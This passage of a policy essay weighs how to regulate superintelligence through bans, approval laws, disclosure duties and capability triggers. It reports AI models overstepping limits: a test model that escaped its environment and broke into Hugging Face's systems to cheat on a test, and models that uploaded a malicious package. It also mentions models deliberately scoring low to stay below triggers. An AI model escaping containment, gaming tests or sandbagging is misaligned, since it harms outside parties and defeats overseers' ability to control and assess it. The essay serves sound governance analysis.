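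In their 2004 report on nanotechnology, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering judged self-replicating nanorobots too remote to regulate. They concentrated on nanoparticles, the tiny particles that companies were already putting into products such as sunscreen, and recommended that regulators test them as new chemicals. Nobody has built a self-replicating nanorobot in the 22 years since, so leaving them unregulated has done no harm so far.

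Regulating the machines was premature because nobody knew how to build them and hardly anyone was trying. The academies' judgement did not depend on the machines being physically impossible. Bacteria are microscopic and copy themselves, so physics plainly allows something similar. Mirror bacteria are a different case if Adamala is right that the remaining steps to making them are known. Superintelligence differs mainly because several of the world's richest companies are working on it, although nobody can confidently list the remaining steps.

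Expert opinion about which technologies are remote can also go out of date quickly. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, then the leading nuclear physicist, said that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". He said this with good reason, because nearly all the particles in his experiments missed their targets, so the bombardment used far more energy than it released. The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon thought of a way round the problem, a chain reaction in which each neutron that splits an atom releases two more. After 80 doublings, the reaction would reach about 10²⁴ atoms, as many as there are in half a kilogram of uranium. Chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938. A reactor ran in Chicago four years later, and the first atomic bomb exploded in July 1945.

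Rutherford's denial held only for the methods he knew. People retell the story because the mistake was so spectacular, so it is weak evidence of how often such denials fail. It also gives limited support to the case for early regulation. A legislature that had ignored Rutherford in 1933 could not have written a useful rule, because nobody yet knew that uranium mattered. Physicists knew by early 1939, which left about six years before the bomb.

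### How superintelligence compares

| Target | Could a rule define it? | Did steps towards it have other uses? | Who wanted it? | Could others see a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental weapons | Roughly, by the damage | Yes, such as bringing rain to farms | Some armed forces | Large effects, though perhaps not their cause |
| Blinding lasers | Yes, by what the weapon is designed to do | Yes, such as measuring distances | Some armies and arms makers | Injuries, but not stockpiles |
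| Cloned babies | Yes, once the law named the right step | Yes, stem-cell research | A few doctors and would-be parents | Probably, by a genetic test after birth |
| Mirror bacteria | Yes, by the handedness of their molecules | Yes, drugs and basic research | Very few people | Perhaps, through purchases of ingredients |
| Self-replicating nanorobots | Roughly | Yes, other nanotechnology | Almost nobody | Unclear |
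| Superintelligence | Disputed | Yes, most AI research | Some of the world's largest companies | Large data centres, but not better algorithms |

The convention on environmental weapons defines what it prohibits by its effects. This works for a ban on use, because the damage shows that someone has broken the ban. A ban on building superintelligence would have to identify the system before it did any harm, so supporters of such a ban turn to proxies such as limits on compute.

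Prohibiting a technology without blocking other uses of the same work is harder for AI than for most of the earlier technologies. Placing a cloned embryo in a womb has hardly any purpose except producing a cloned baby, so the British law could prohibit that step without prohibiting the research. AI has no obvious equivalent. Training a more capable general model may be the last step towards superintelligence, but it is also how companies make their next product. Letting AI carry out AI research without people is perhaps the closest equivalent, but companies want to do that too.

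The difference in money is even greater. Ireland notes that the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million in 2019 to a project to build mirror cells. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than 50,000 times as much on data centres and other capital projects in a single quarter of 2026. Not all of that was for AI, let alone superintelligence, but no early ban in the table had to overcome commercial interests close to that size. Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts mirror bacteria, which seem to offer few benefits, with nuclear weapons, which gave states a strategic advantage. In that respect, superintelligence is much more like nuclear weapons.

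Governments can find a large data centre more easily than a small biology laboratory, though better algorithms would reduce that advantage by letting developers use smaller data centres.

### Bans that failed

These examples are a selected sample. People who favour early bans remember the ones that held, and governments may never ban a technology that has powerful backers. Suppose governments ban ten technologies that do not exist, and only one turns out to be feasible and attractive. The other nine bans will look successful even if none of the ten changes anyone's behaviour.

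Some early rules failed to prevent what they banned. In 2003, China's health ministry forbade fertility clinics to alter the genes of embryos intended for pregnancy, long before there was a practical way to do it. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited. A court later sent him to prison.

An older failure is more relevant to Kaplan's slogan. At the Hague in 1899, several powers agreed not to use projectiles whose only purpose was to spread poisonous gas. No army had such a shell in practical use. The American delegate Alfred Thayer Mahan refused to support the ban, partly because he thought nobody could judge a weapon that nobody had properly tested. In 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders, which were not projectiles, and both sides went on to fire gas shells in huge numbers. The signatories had shown that countries could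 ban a weapon before it existed, but the ban collapsed once the weapon existed and armies at war thought it might help them win.

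## What AI rules would cost and achieve if superintelligence never came

If superintelligence never comes, a rule's other benefits have to justify all the burdens it imposes. A ban on superintelligence would be hard to justify this way, because it has to restrict a lot of ordinary AI work to stop one product. Rules on approval, testing and use are easier to justify, because they mostly address harm that existing AI can do.

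### A ban has to restrict something else

The most detailed text for a ban is *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose leaders wrote the book it accompanies, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, an ability no inspector could safely test for. MIRI would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so the treaty limits computing power as a proxy.

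| Compute used in training | Treatment under the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No controls |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer's government reports the plan and code to a new international agency, which can monitor or pause the training |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, unless the agency grants an exception |

The treaty would also require anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips to keep it at monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. At the same efficiency, a data centre with 100,000 of them would pass the upper limit of 10²⁴ in less than three hours. Developers had already trained 50 to 100 models beyond that limit by mid-2025.

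A fixed limit on compute becomes weaker as algorithms improve. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result threefold each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, then in five years a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what would take about 2.4 × 10²⁶ today. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) proposed the same upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but described such thresholds as "imperfect proxies" and expected governments to keep lowering them. A limit that fell to a third of its level each year would reach about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP in five years. Sixteen chips can do that much computation in three days, so the limit would apply to small companies and university laboratories.

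MIRI's solution is to restrict research as well. Its agency could ban or supervise any work that makes leading models more capable or cheaper to train, improves AI chips, or explores AI methods other than machine learning. If Anyone Builds It guesses that outlawing the publication of new algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9 per cent of people. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, so this would leave roughly 70 of them for the police and intelligence agencies to deal with. To find them, the agency could interview researchers and track where they work and live.

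Kaplan objected that no test separates research on superintelligence from other AI research. The treaty uses no such test. Any unauthorised AI development that breaks its limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", so inspectors can count operations without judging motives. This makes the ban easier to enforce, but it also confirms Kaplan's complaint about how much a ban would cover.

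MIRI has a better answer to Kaplan's point that data centres have many uses. In Persuasion, he compares suspicion of large data centres to assuming that every speedboat off South America is carrying drugs. Under the treaty, satellites would only help to find the data centres, and inspectors would check on site what the chips were doing, much as a coastguard can board a speedboat and search it. The inspectors would use cameras and measurements of power use. Chips have to exchange much more data to train a model than to run a finished one, so the agency could also require connections between chips that are fast enough to run models but too slow to train them.

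It is harder to tell what a finished model is working on. According to the draft, this mattered little in August 2025, because it was not obvious that existing models could contribute much to building a superintelligence. AI now does a good deal of AI research, so that assumption is out of date. If OpenAI ran 10,000 agents for 88 hours again, inspectors would have to find out whether the agents were proving theorems or designing a better training method. The draft warns that such checks might become impossible as models improve.

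Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) revised the plan for MIRI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* and acknowledge its drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would lose money. They see some risk that the agreement would help authoritarian governments, though less than the present course does. People could keep using existing models, and the original draft allows exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

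Scher and colleagues argue that a halt would also reduce mass unemployment, military instability and the misuse of powerful AI, so people who don't fear superintelligence might support it. That is true of people who think AI in general is advancing too fast, since no narrower rule would slow all of it down. Anyone else would be giving up a great deal for these benefits. If superintelligence is impossible, the treaty would hold general-purpose AI near its 2025 level for decades to prevent harms such as hacking, which governments could reduce without stopping the research.

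### Approval before release

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced AI models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but none is law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and would leave the testing to independent organisations. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards.

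The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, is stricter. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models even before the companies used them internally. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a release from her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs gives a reason for the bill that would be just as good if superintelligence were impossible: models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

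The cost to taxpayers would probably be small. An earlier House draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would give the federal government's AI testing centre $100 million a year, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent about that much every hour on data centres and other capital projects in the third quarter of 2026.

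Delay would be a bigger drawback. If every review took a month, each model would reach the public a month late. But models would keep improving at nearly the same rate, because a company can work on its next model while it waits. O'Shaughnessy (2023) warns in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, a Carnegie Endowment article, that licences could also make it hard for small companies and open-source developers to compete with large ones. Exempting smaller developers would reduce that problem. For example, Cybersecurity Dive reports that the Great American AI Act's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

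One power in the SAFE AI Act could delay AI progress much more than a review would. The testing centre could limit how fast a company's models improve, or how much compute and other resources go into them. It could also require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research. A limit that halved the rate of progress for four years would leave everyone two years behind. If superintelligence is impossible, much of that delay would serve no purpose, though the centre would not have to use the power. Hashim and colleagues worry instead that the bill would act too late, because most of it would take effect only after 18 months. The Commerce Secretary could, however, order emergency halts almost immediately.

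### Testing and disclosure

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act is due to impose similar duties from January 2027. The Illinois legislature has passed a similar bill that also requires independent audits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

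The European Union's duties for makers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine companies a year later. All makers must document their models, with some exceptions for open ones. If a model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, its maker normally must also test it for large-scale risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

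These laws also use compute as a proxy, but a badly chosen threshold does less damage here than in a ban. A company whose harmless model passes 10²⁶ FLOP has to write some reports, but can still sell the model. The leading companies already do much of the required testing. Industry has objected more strongly to the Great American AI Act's twice-yearly audits and its rules on sharing data. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* gives the penalty as $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for any company large enough to be covered, so refusing to disclose would cost only slightly more than the small cost of complying.

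Congress might still override the state laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft act could displace three state laws on advanced AI developers. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reported in December that nobody had formally introduced the draft. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, the version of that act introduced in July would also have stopped states from passing new laws on the subject. But Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws.

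### Rules on use

Much of the law that covers uses of AI was written before today's AI systems existed. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (Sharma, 2024) lists the American agencies that can already apply it. The Food and Drug Administration regulates medical software, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission deals with discrimination in hiring, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against unfair or deceptive business practices.

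These rules on AI use would cost nothing extra if superintelligence proved impossible, since nobody adopted them out of concern about it. But they leave gaps. The FTC, for instance, has no authority over police departments and little over banks. More importantly, the rules apply when someone puts a system to work, and the most alarming incidents of 2026 happened before that point, while companies were testing their models.

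### Which rules would have applied in 2026?

In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Kaplan, OpenAI had turned off the model's safeguards and told it to attempt advanced attacks, and the model broke in to cheat on the test. A lawyer quoted by Newsweek says hundreds of agents worked together in the incident.

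Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more cases. Anthropic staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

Kaplan points out that the OpenAI model did not set goals of its own after escaping. It finished its task and reported the results. This is a fair argument against calling the incident a machine rebellion, but the model's entry into Hugging Face's systems was still a problem for the company.

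| Rule | Position in July 2026 | Probable effect on the break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's treaty | A draft | No such models, had it applied since 2025 |
| MONITOR Act | Not yet introduced | Little, because approval comes before release and these were tests |
| SAFE AI Act | Not yet published | Government evaluators on site, and liability for the damage |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced that month | A report within 72 hours |
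| California's SB 53 | In force | No compulsory report |
| EU duties | In force, with fines from August | A report only if the harm was serious |
| FTC's existing powers | In force | An investigation |

Under California's SB 53, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), which describes the bill's July version, lists "loss of control" without that condition. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that three of the bill's four grounds for a report require no harm. The broader wording seems better because regulators would also learn from accidents that did little damage.

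Short of a ban, the SAFE AI Act would probably have helped most, because it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. A victim might struggle to use current computer-crime law against a company that never meant its model to break in. But requiring more tests would also give models more opportunities to escape, so a testing law should include rules on isolating the tests. The FTC has used its existing powers to demand documents from Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

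Mythos raised a different problem, because Anthropic worried about what customers might do with the model's hacking ability. In April 2026 Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations so they could repair their software first. No American law required this, but an approval law could have made a less careful company do the same.

Kaplan doubts the headline claim that Mythos found more than 10,000 severe flaws within hours, and suspects that many were the same few flaws in different forms. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) partly supports this scepticism. It found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but showed no clear practical gain in finding them. Kaplan also says that the system could probably repair flaws almost as quickly as it found them. But thousands of organisations would still have to install the repairs,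 and delaying the system's release would give them time to do so.

Approval would have done much less about the cyberattacks of autumn 2026. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were using cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. An American regulator cannot recall an open model that people have already downloaded. The Centre thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. Rules requiring hospitals, banks and power companies to protect their systems would therefore do more to prevent such attacks than rules on AI developers, and they would be worth having even if AI never improved again.

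### Does superintelligence distract from present harms?

O'Shaughnessy argues that attention to superintelligence can take lawmakers' limited time and political capital away from other problems. He cites the voluntary promises that the White House negotiated with AI companies in 2023, which covered only models more powerful than any then available. He also cites Sam Altman's testimony to Congress that year, in which Altman proposed licences for future systems and, in O'Shaughnessy's account, avoided hard questions about the products OpenAI was already selling.

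Both examples suggest that companies find it convenient to discuss the future, but they don't show that Congress would otherwise have dealt with current problems. Congress had failed for years to pass a general privacy law before superintelligence became a political subject.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested part of the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments, they showed news headlines to 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present problems such as bias and misinformation, which still concerned them more. This is good evidence against distraction among the public, but weaker evidence about legislators, who have to choose which bills to debate.

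Recent laws and bills do not show much crowding out either. The EU's AI Act covers both large-scale risks from powerful models and everyday problems such as discrimination. Newsweek reports that the bills introduced on the first day of California's new legislative session cover self-improving AI as well as workers and consumers' data. These examples cannot settle the question, because nobody knows what legislators would have done if they had never heard of superintelligence.

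O'Shaughnessy also worries that if governments treat AI as a matter of national security, they may make the important decisions in meetings that exclude civil rights groups and poorer countries. A survey of the public cannot test whether this would happen, but a government could reduce the danger by keeping rules on hiring, privacy and policing with the agencies that already handle them.

### Products that cannot work

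For some AI products, impossibility is the reason to regulate. Sharma calls a system "Impossible AI" if its makers claim it can do something that no AI could ever do. One example is software meant to detect criminality from a photograph of a face. Criminality is not a physical trait, so more data and better algorithms would not help. Yet an Israeli company, Faception, has claimed to identify terrorists from their faces and compared its method to a blood test.

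Regulation could still prevent harm if superintelligence is impossible. A machine that nobody can build may not hurt anyone, but companies can build and sell programs that can't do what the companies claim. For example, a police officer who trusts a program sold to detect criminality in faces may arrest an innocent person.

Sharma also discusses software that supposedly recognises emotions. People and cultures express feelings differently, so facial expressions do not reveal them in a uniform way. The first draft of the EU's AI Act would only have required companies to tell people when they used such software. Campaigners objected that this would give legal approval to a pseudoscience. The final law bans the software in workplaces and schools, with some exceptions.

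Exaggerating what a product can do may lead to the wrong rule. Sharma gives the example of Senator Jeff Merkley, who feared that emotion recognition would help governments accurately pick out dissidents in a crowd. That fear might lead to a ban on the software at protests, but employers could still reject job applicants on the basis of its meaningless scores. The fear would also support the sellers' claim that the software works. Critics of AI companies take a similar risk if they repeat the companies' promises about superintelligence without checking them.

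Impossibility is as hard to prove here as it is for superintelligence. Some of Sharma's examples are debatable, such as software that predicts where crimes will happen. Burglaries tend to cluster, so a program can do better than chance, even if police gain little from it and biased records lead them to the wrong neighbourhoods.

Regulators can avoid arguing about what AI could ever do by asking sellers to show that their products work now. Sharma criticises the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission for asking whether hiring software is biased without first asking whether it predicts anything useful. The FTC addressed performance directly in September 2024, when it announced a case against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer". The agency alleged that the company had never tested whether its product performed as well as a human lawyer, so it did not have to prove that no machine could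 ever practise law.

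## Rules that tighten as evidence arrives

A legislature could regulate AI without deciding whether superintelligence is possible, much as the Federal Trade Commission acted against DoNotPay without deciding what machines could ever do. The law would require regular measurements of AI progress, set in advance a result that triggers stricter rules, and state what developers must do once they reach it. Until then, it would require little more than the measurements. This would keep the stricter rules available while people learn more.

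### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report (January 2025), which about 100 experts wrote with Yoshua Bengio as chair, describes an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early, on limited evidence, may impose rules that prove useless or unnecessary. If it waits for strong evidence, society may be unprepared and some measures may no longer work. The experts mention triggers as one way to cope, along with rules that require developers to show a model is safe before they release it.

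People disagree about how much evidence a government should have before it acts. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *Science* in July 2025 that evidence should shape AI policy, and that policy should help produce evidence faster. Earlier that year, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell criticised calls for "evidence-based" policy in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They accept that evidence is irreplaceable, but think that demanding too much of it before regulating leads governments to neglect some risks. Companies choose what to publish, and harms that have already happened are easier to study than new ones. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues conclude that the first aim of AI regulation should be to produce evidence, for instance through independent risk assessments and protection for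 whistleblowers.

Both groups therefore want rules that produce evidence. They differ more over what a government should do while the evidence is still weak. Superintelligence is an extreme case because nobody can study the harm done by a machine that does not exist. With a trigger, both sides must say in advance how much evidence is enough, so a company cannot ask for more after an unwelcome result. But for now, choosing the threshold is partly guesswork.

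### One trigger from start to finish

Suppose a legislature worries about AI that improves AI, and passes a law whose stricter rules apply once AI does 80 per cent of a developer's AI research without people. The figures are invented, but parts of the example resemble real proposals. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and evaluators who work inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

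The law might work like this:

1. Every three months, government evaluators at each large developer draw 400 pieces of research work at random from its records. A piece could be a change to the code, a choice of experiment or a judgement about a result.
2. The evaluators record whether a person did each piece, or checked it carefully enough to catch a serious mistake. If not, it counts as work that AI did alone.
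3. If AI did at least 320 of the 400 pieces alone, the evaluators draw 400 more within two weeks. The developer meets the trigger if the share across both samples is at least 80 per cent.
4. From then on, the developer must wait 90 days after training each new model before using it for AI research. Evaluators spend that time testing whether people can still understand and monitor what the model does.
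5. If the model fails those tests, the wait continues until it passes. The developer can carry on doing research with its older models.

The second sample protects the developer from bad luck. If the true share is 80 per cent, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way for a sample of 400 and just under three for a sample of 800.

The choice of 80 per cent comes from Amdahl's law, which also limits how much automation can speed up research. If AI does a share *s* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace, research can go at most

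1/(1 − *s*)

times as fast as before. That is twice as fast at 50 per cent, five times at 80 per cent and 20 times at 95 per cent. A legislature that thought regulators could keep up with a fivefold acceleration, but not a twentyfold one, would want the rule to apply well before 95 per cent.

Imagine a developer whose share is 55, 66, 74 and then 83 per cent in successive quarters. In the first three, it only has to give the evaluators access. In the fourth, a second sample confirms the result and the waiting rule takes effect. If the developer finishes a new model on 1 March, its researchers have to use the old one until the end of May. Each round of self-improvement would therefore take at least three months, so new models could start building their successors at most about four times a year. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* that Amodei has proposed a similar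 wait. Under his proposal, for a period after training a new model, a developer would not use internal models capable of advancing the frontier to build stronger AI.

The law also needs a way to end. It could expire after five years if no developer had met the trigger. If one had, the waiting rule could lapse once the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen by less than five points in two years. At the recent pace, it would rise by about 28. But the waiting rule might have caused the slowdown, so before lifting it, the evaluators should check whether the newest models do better research than the ones they replaced. If they don't, progress has stopped, at least by this route, and the wait serves no purpose.

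Whether the trigger is met depends heavily on how the law defines research. If the law measured research by lines of code, Claude's share of the code written at Anthropic would already have met the trigger by June 2026, although people still directed the work.

### Limits based on how well a model predicts text

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that Altman and Brockman want limits even on AI that shares human goals, because something far beyond human understanding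 might also be beyond human control.

The proposal's first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the post gives no figure for that threshold, names no one to check compliance, and sets no penalty for breaking the rules.

OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had suggested eight days earlier. It shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives the tokens that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

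(1/(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*n*)

Suppose a model gives the four tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. These multiply to 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the model's perplexity is 4. On average, it was as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave every token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Pretraining loss, which developers usually quote, is the logarithm of perplexity, so the two measures rank models in the same order.

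Perplexity has an advantage over compute as a proxy because it also reflects improvements in algorithms. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53.

But perplexity is hard to compare between companies. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the score depends on how a model divides text into tokens. If another model split the text above into eight shorter tokens and also gave the whole text a probability of 1/256, its perplexity would be 2 instead of 4, even though it predicted the text equally well. Regulators could avoid this problem by calculating the score per character and testing every model on the same hidden text.

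More seriously, perplexity provides no useful human baseline. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting the next token than a small version of GPT-3. AI therefore passed people on this measure years ago, when it was clearly not superintelligent. OpenAI could use perplexity to rank models, but it would need another test to measure how far a model exceeds people.

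Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December. He led the 2020 work on scaling and is not the Jerry Kaplan who opposes a ban. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but found three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

First, it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing well. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, a 2026 post on the Chinese blog 极客慢生活, gives the losses from his article for four OpenAI models, and 凤凰网 gives the same models' scores on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability.

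| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |

A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the most capable of the four. Mowshowitz sees the same weakness in OpenAI's figures, which show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Pretraining has improved quickly since then. Toby Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured loss explains the shape of the curve, but Mowshowitz doubts it.

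Jared Kaplan also thinks loss is easy to game. A developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its practice tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

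These criticisms are convincing against using loss as the only measure, and Pachocki had already suggested combining it with others. Jared Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) likewise argues that the share of development work done by AI deserves at least as much attention as the usual performance scores. Using several measures makes cheating harder, but a law then has to specify what happens when their results conflict.

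### How triggers can fail

AI capabilities may jump past a threshold between measurements. If a law had required closer monitoring once a model scored 20 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup, and a pause at 50 per cent, GPT-6 Astra would have passed both thresholds at once. Ord warns that recursive self-improvement could make the jumps between releases larger, leaving society no chance to learn from models of intermediate power. Measuring every new model before its developer uses it would help more than measuring every quarter. A legislature can also set the threshold well below the level it fears, though this would cause more false alarms.

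Tests can understate what AI can do. If the trigger had been 80 per cent on the same test, GPT-6 Astra would have scored below it in the standard setup but reached it in the adapted one. Developers that want to stay below a trigger have little reason to look for a setup that raises the score, and a model might deliberately do badly.

The research trigger has a similar weakness, because a company could pay people to approve the AI's work without reading it. Someone who approves 400 changes in an eight-hour day spends an average of 72 seconds on each. Evaluators could plant serious mistakes in the work and count how many the reviewers catch, much as airports test security staff with fake images of weapons.

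Companies and governments may also move a threshold when they get close to it. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That is understandable for a company acting alone, but if every company does the same, the least careful one sets the standard. Developers do sometimes accept delays. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost". *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei disclosed a training delay at Anthropic. A statute would be harder to change than a company's promise, though a legislature can amend it under pressure.

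One country's trigger may not slow other countries either. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. If Lifland is right about how long safety research will take, a national trigger mainly gives countries time to negotiate.

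The restrictions a trigger imposes can matter as much as the threshold that sets it off. Hendrik Luuk (2026) argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that rules should restrict what AI systems may do and know more than how intelligent they are. In one of his simulations, agents searched for improvements by testing ideas on a computer. A highly intelligent agent finished 8.6 times faster than an ordinary one, but only 2.8 times faster when some steps required slow authorisation from outside. These agents could not bypass the authorisation, however, whereas real models broke into outside systems in 2026. Luuk also accepts that such barriers are weaker in purely digital work, which includes most AI research.

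### Should a sceptic accept a trigger?

If nobody ever meets the trigger, the law costs only the measurements. Suppose that these cost $1 billion and that the stricter rule would cost $200 billion. If *q* is the chance that someone meets the trigger, the expected cost in billions of dollars is

1 + 200*q*

A sceptic who puts *q* at 5 per cent expects to pay $11 billion, compared with $200 billion for adopting the stricter rule now.

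However, *q* differs from the chance that superintelligence is feasible. AI might do 80 per cent of AI research and still never become superintelligent, perhaps because the remaining ideas are too hard to find. A sceptic who gives this an even chance should expect the law to cost $101 billion.

So the answer depends on why someone is sceptical. Landgrebe and Smith think no machine will ever match human intelligence, so they should expect people to remain essential to research and the law to impose little burden. A sceptic who expects AI to reach human intelligence and then level off should expect a false alarm, and could reasonably ask for a second condition, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index rising at twice its recent pace. The stricter rule would then not take effect if automated research produced no acceleration. The disadvantage is that the government would have to wait until the acceleration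 had begun, when it would have least time to act.

Some sceptics worry more about the government than about the measurements. A new agency might look for reasons to keep existing, and a legislature that had agreed to set a limit might later lower it. Writing an expiry date and a threshold into the statute would reduce these risks, and sceptics have the most influence over both provisions before the law passes.
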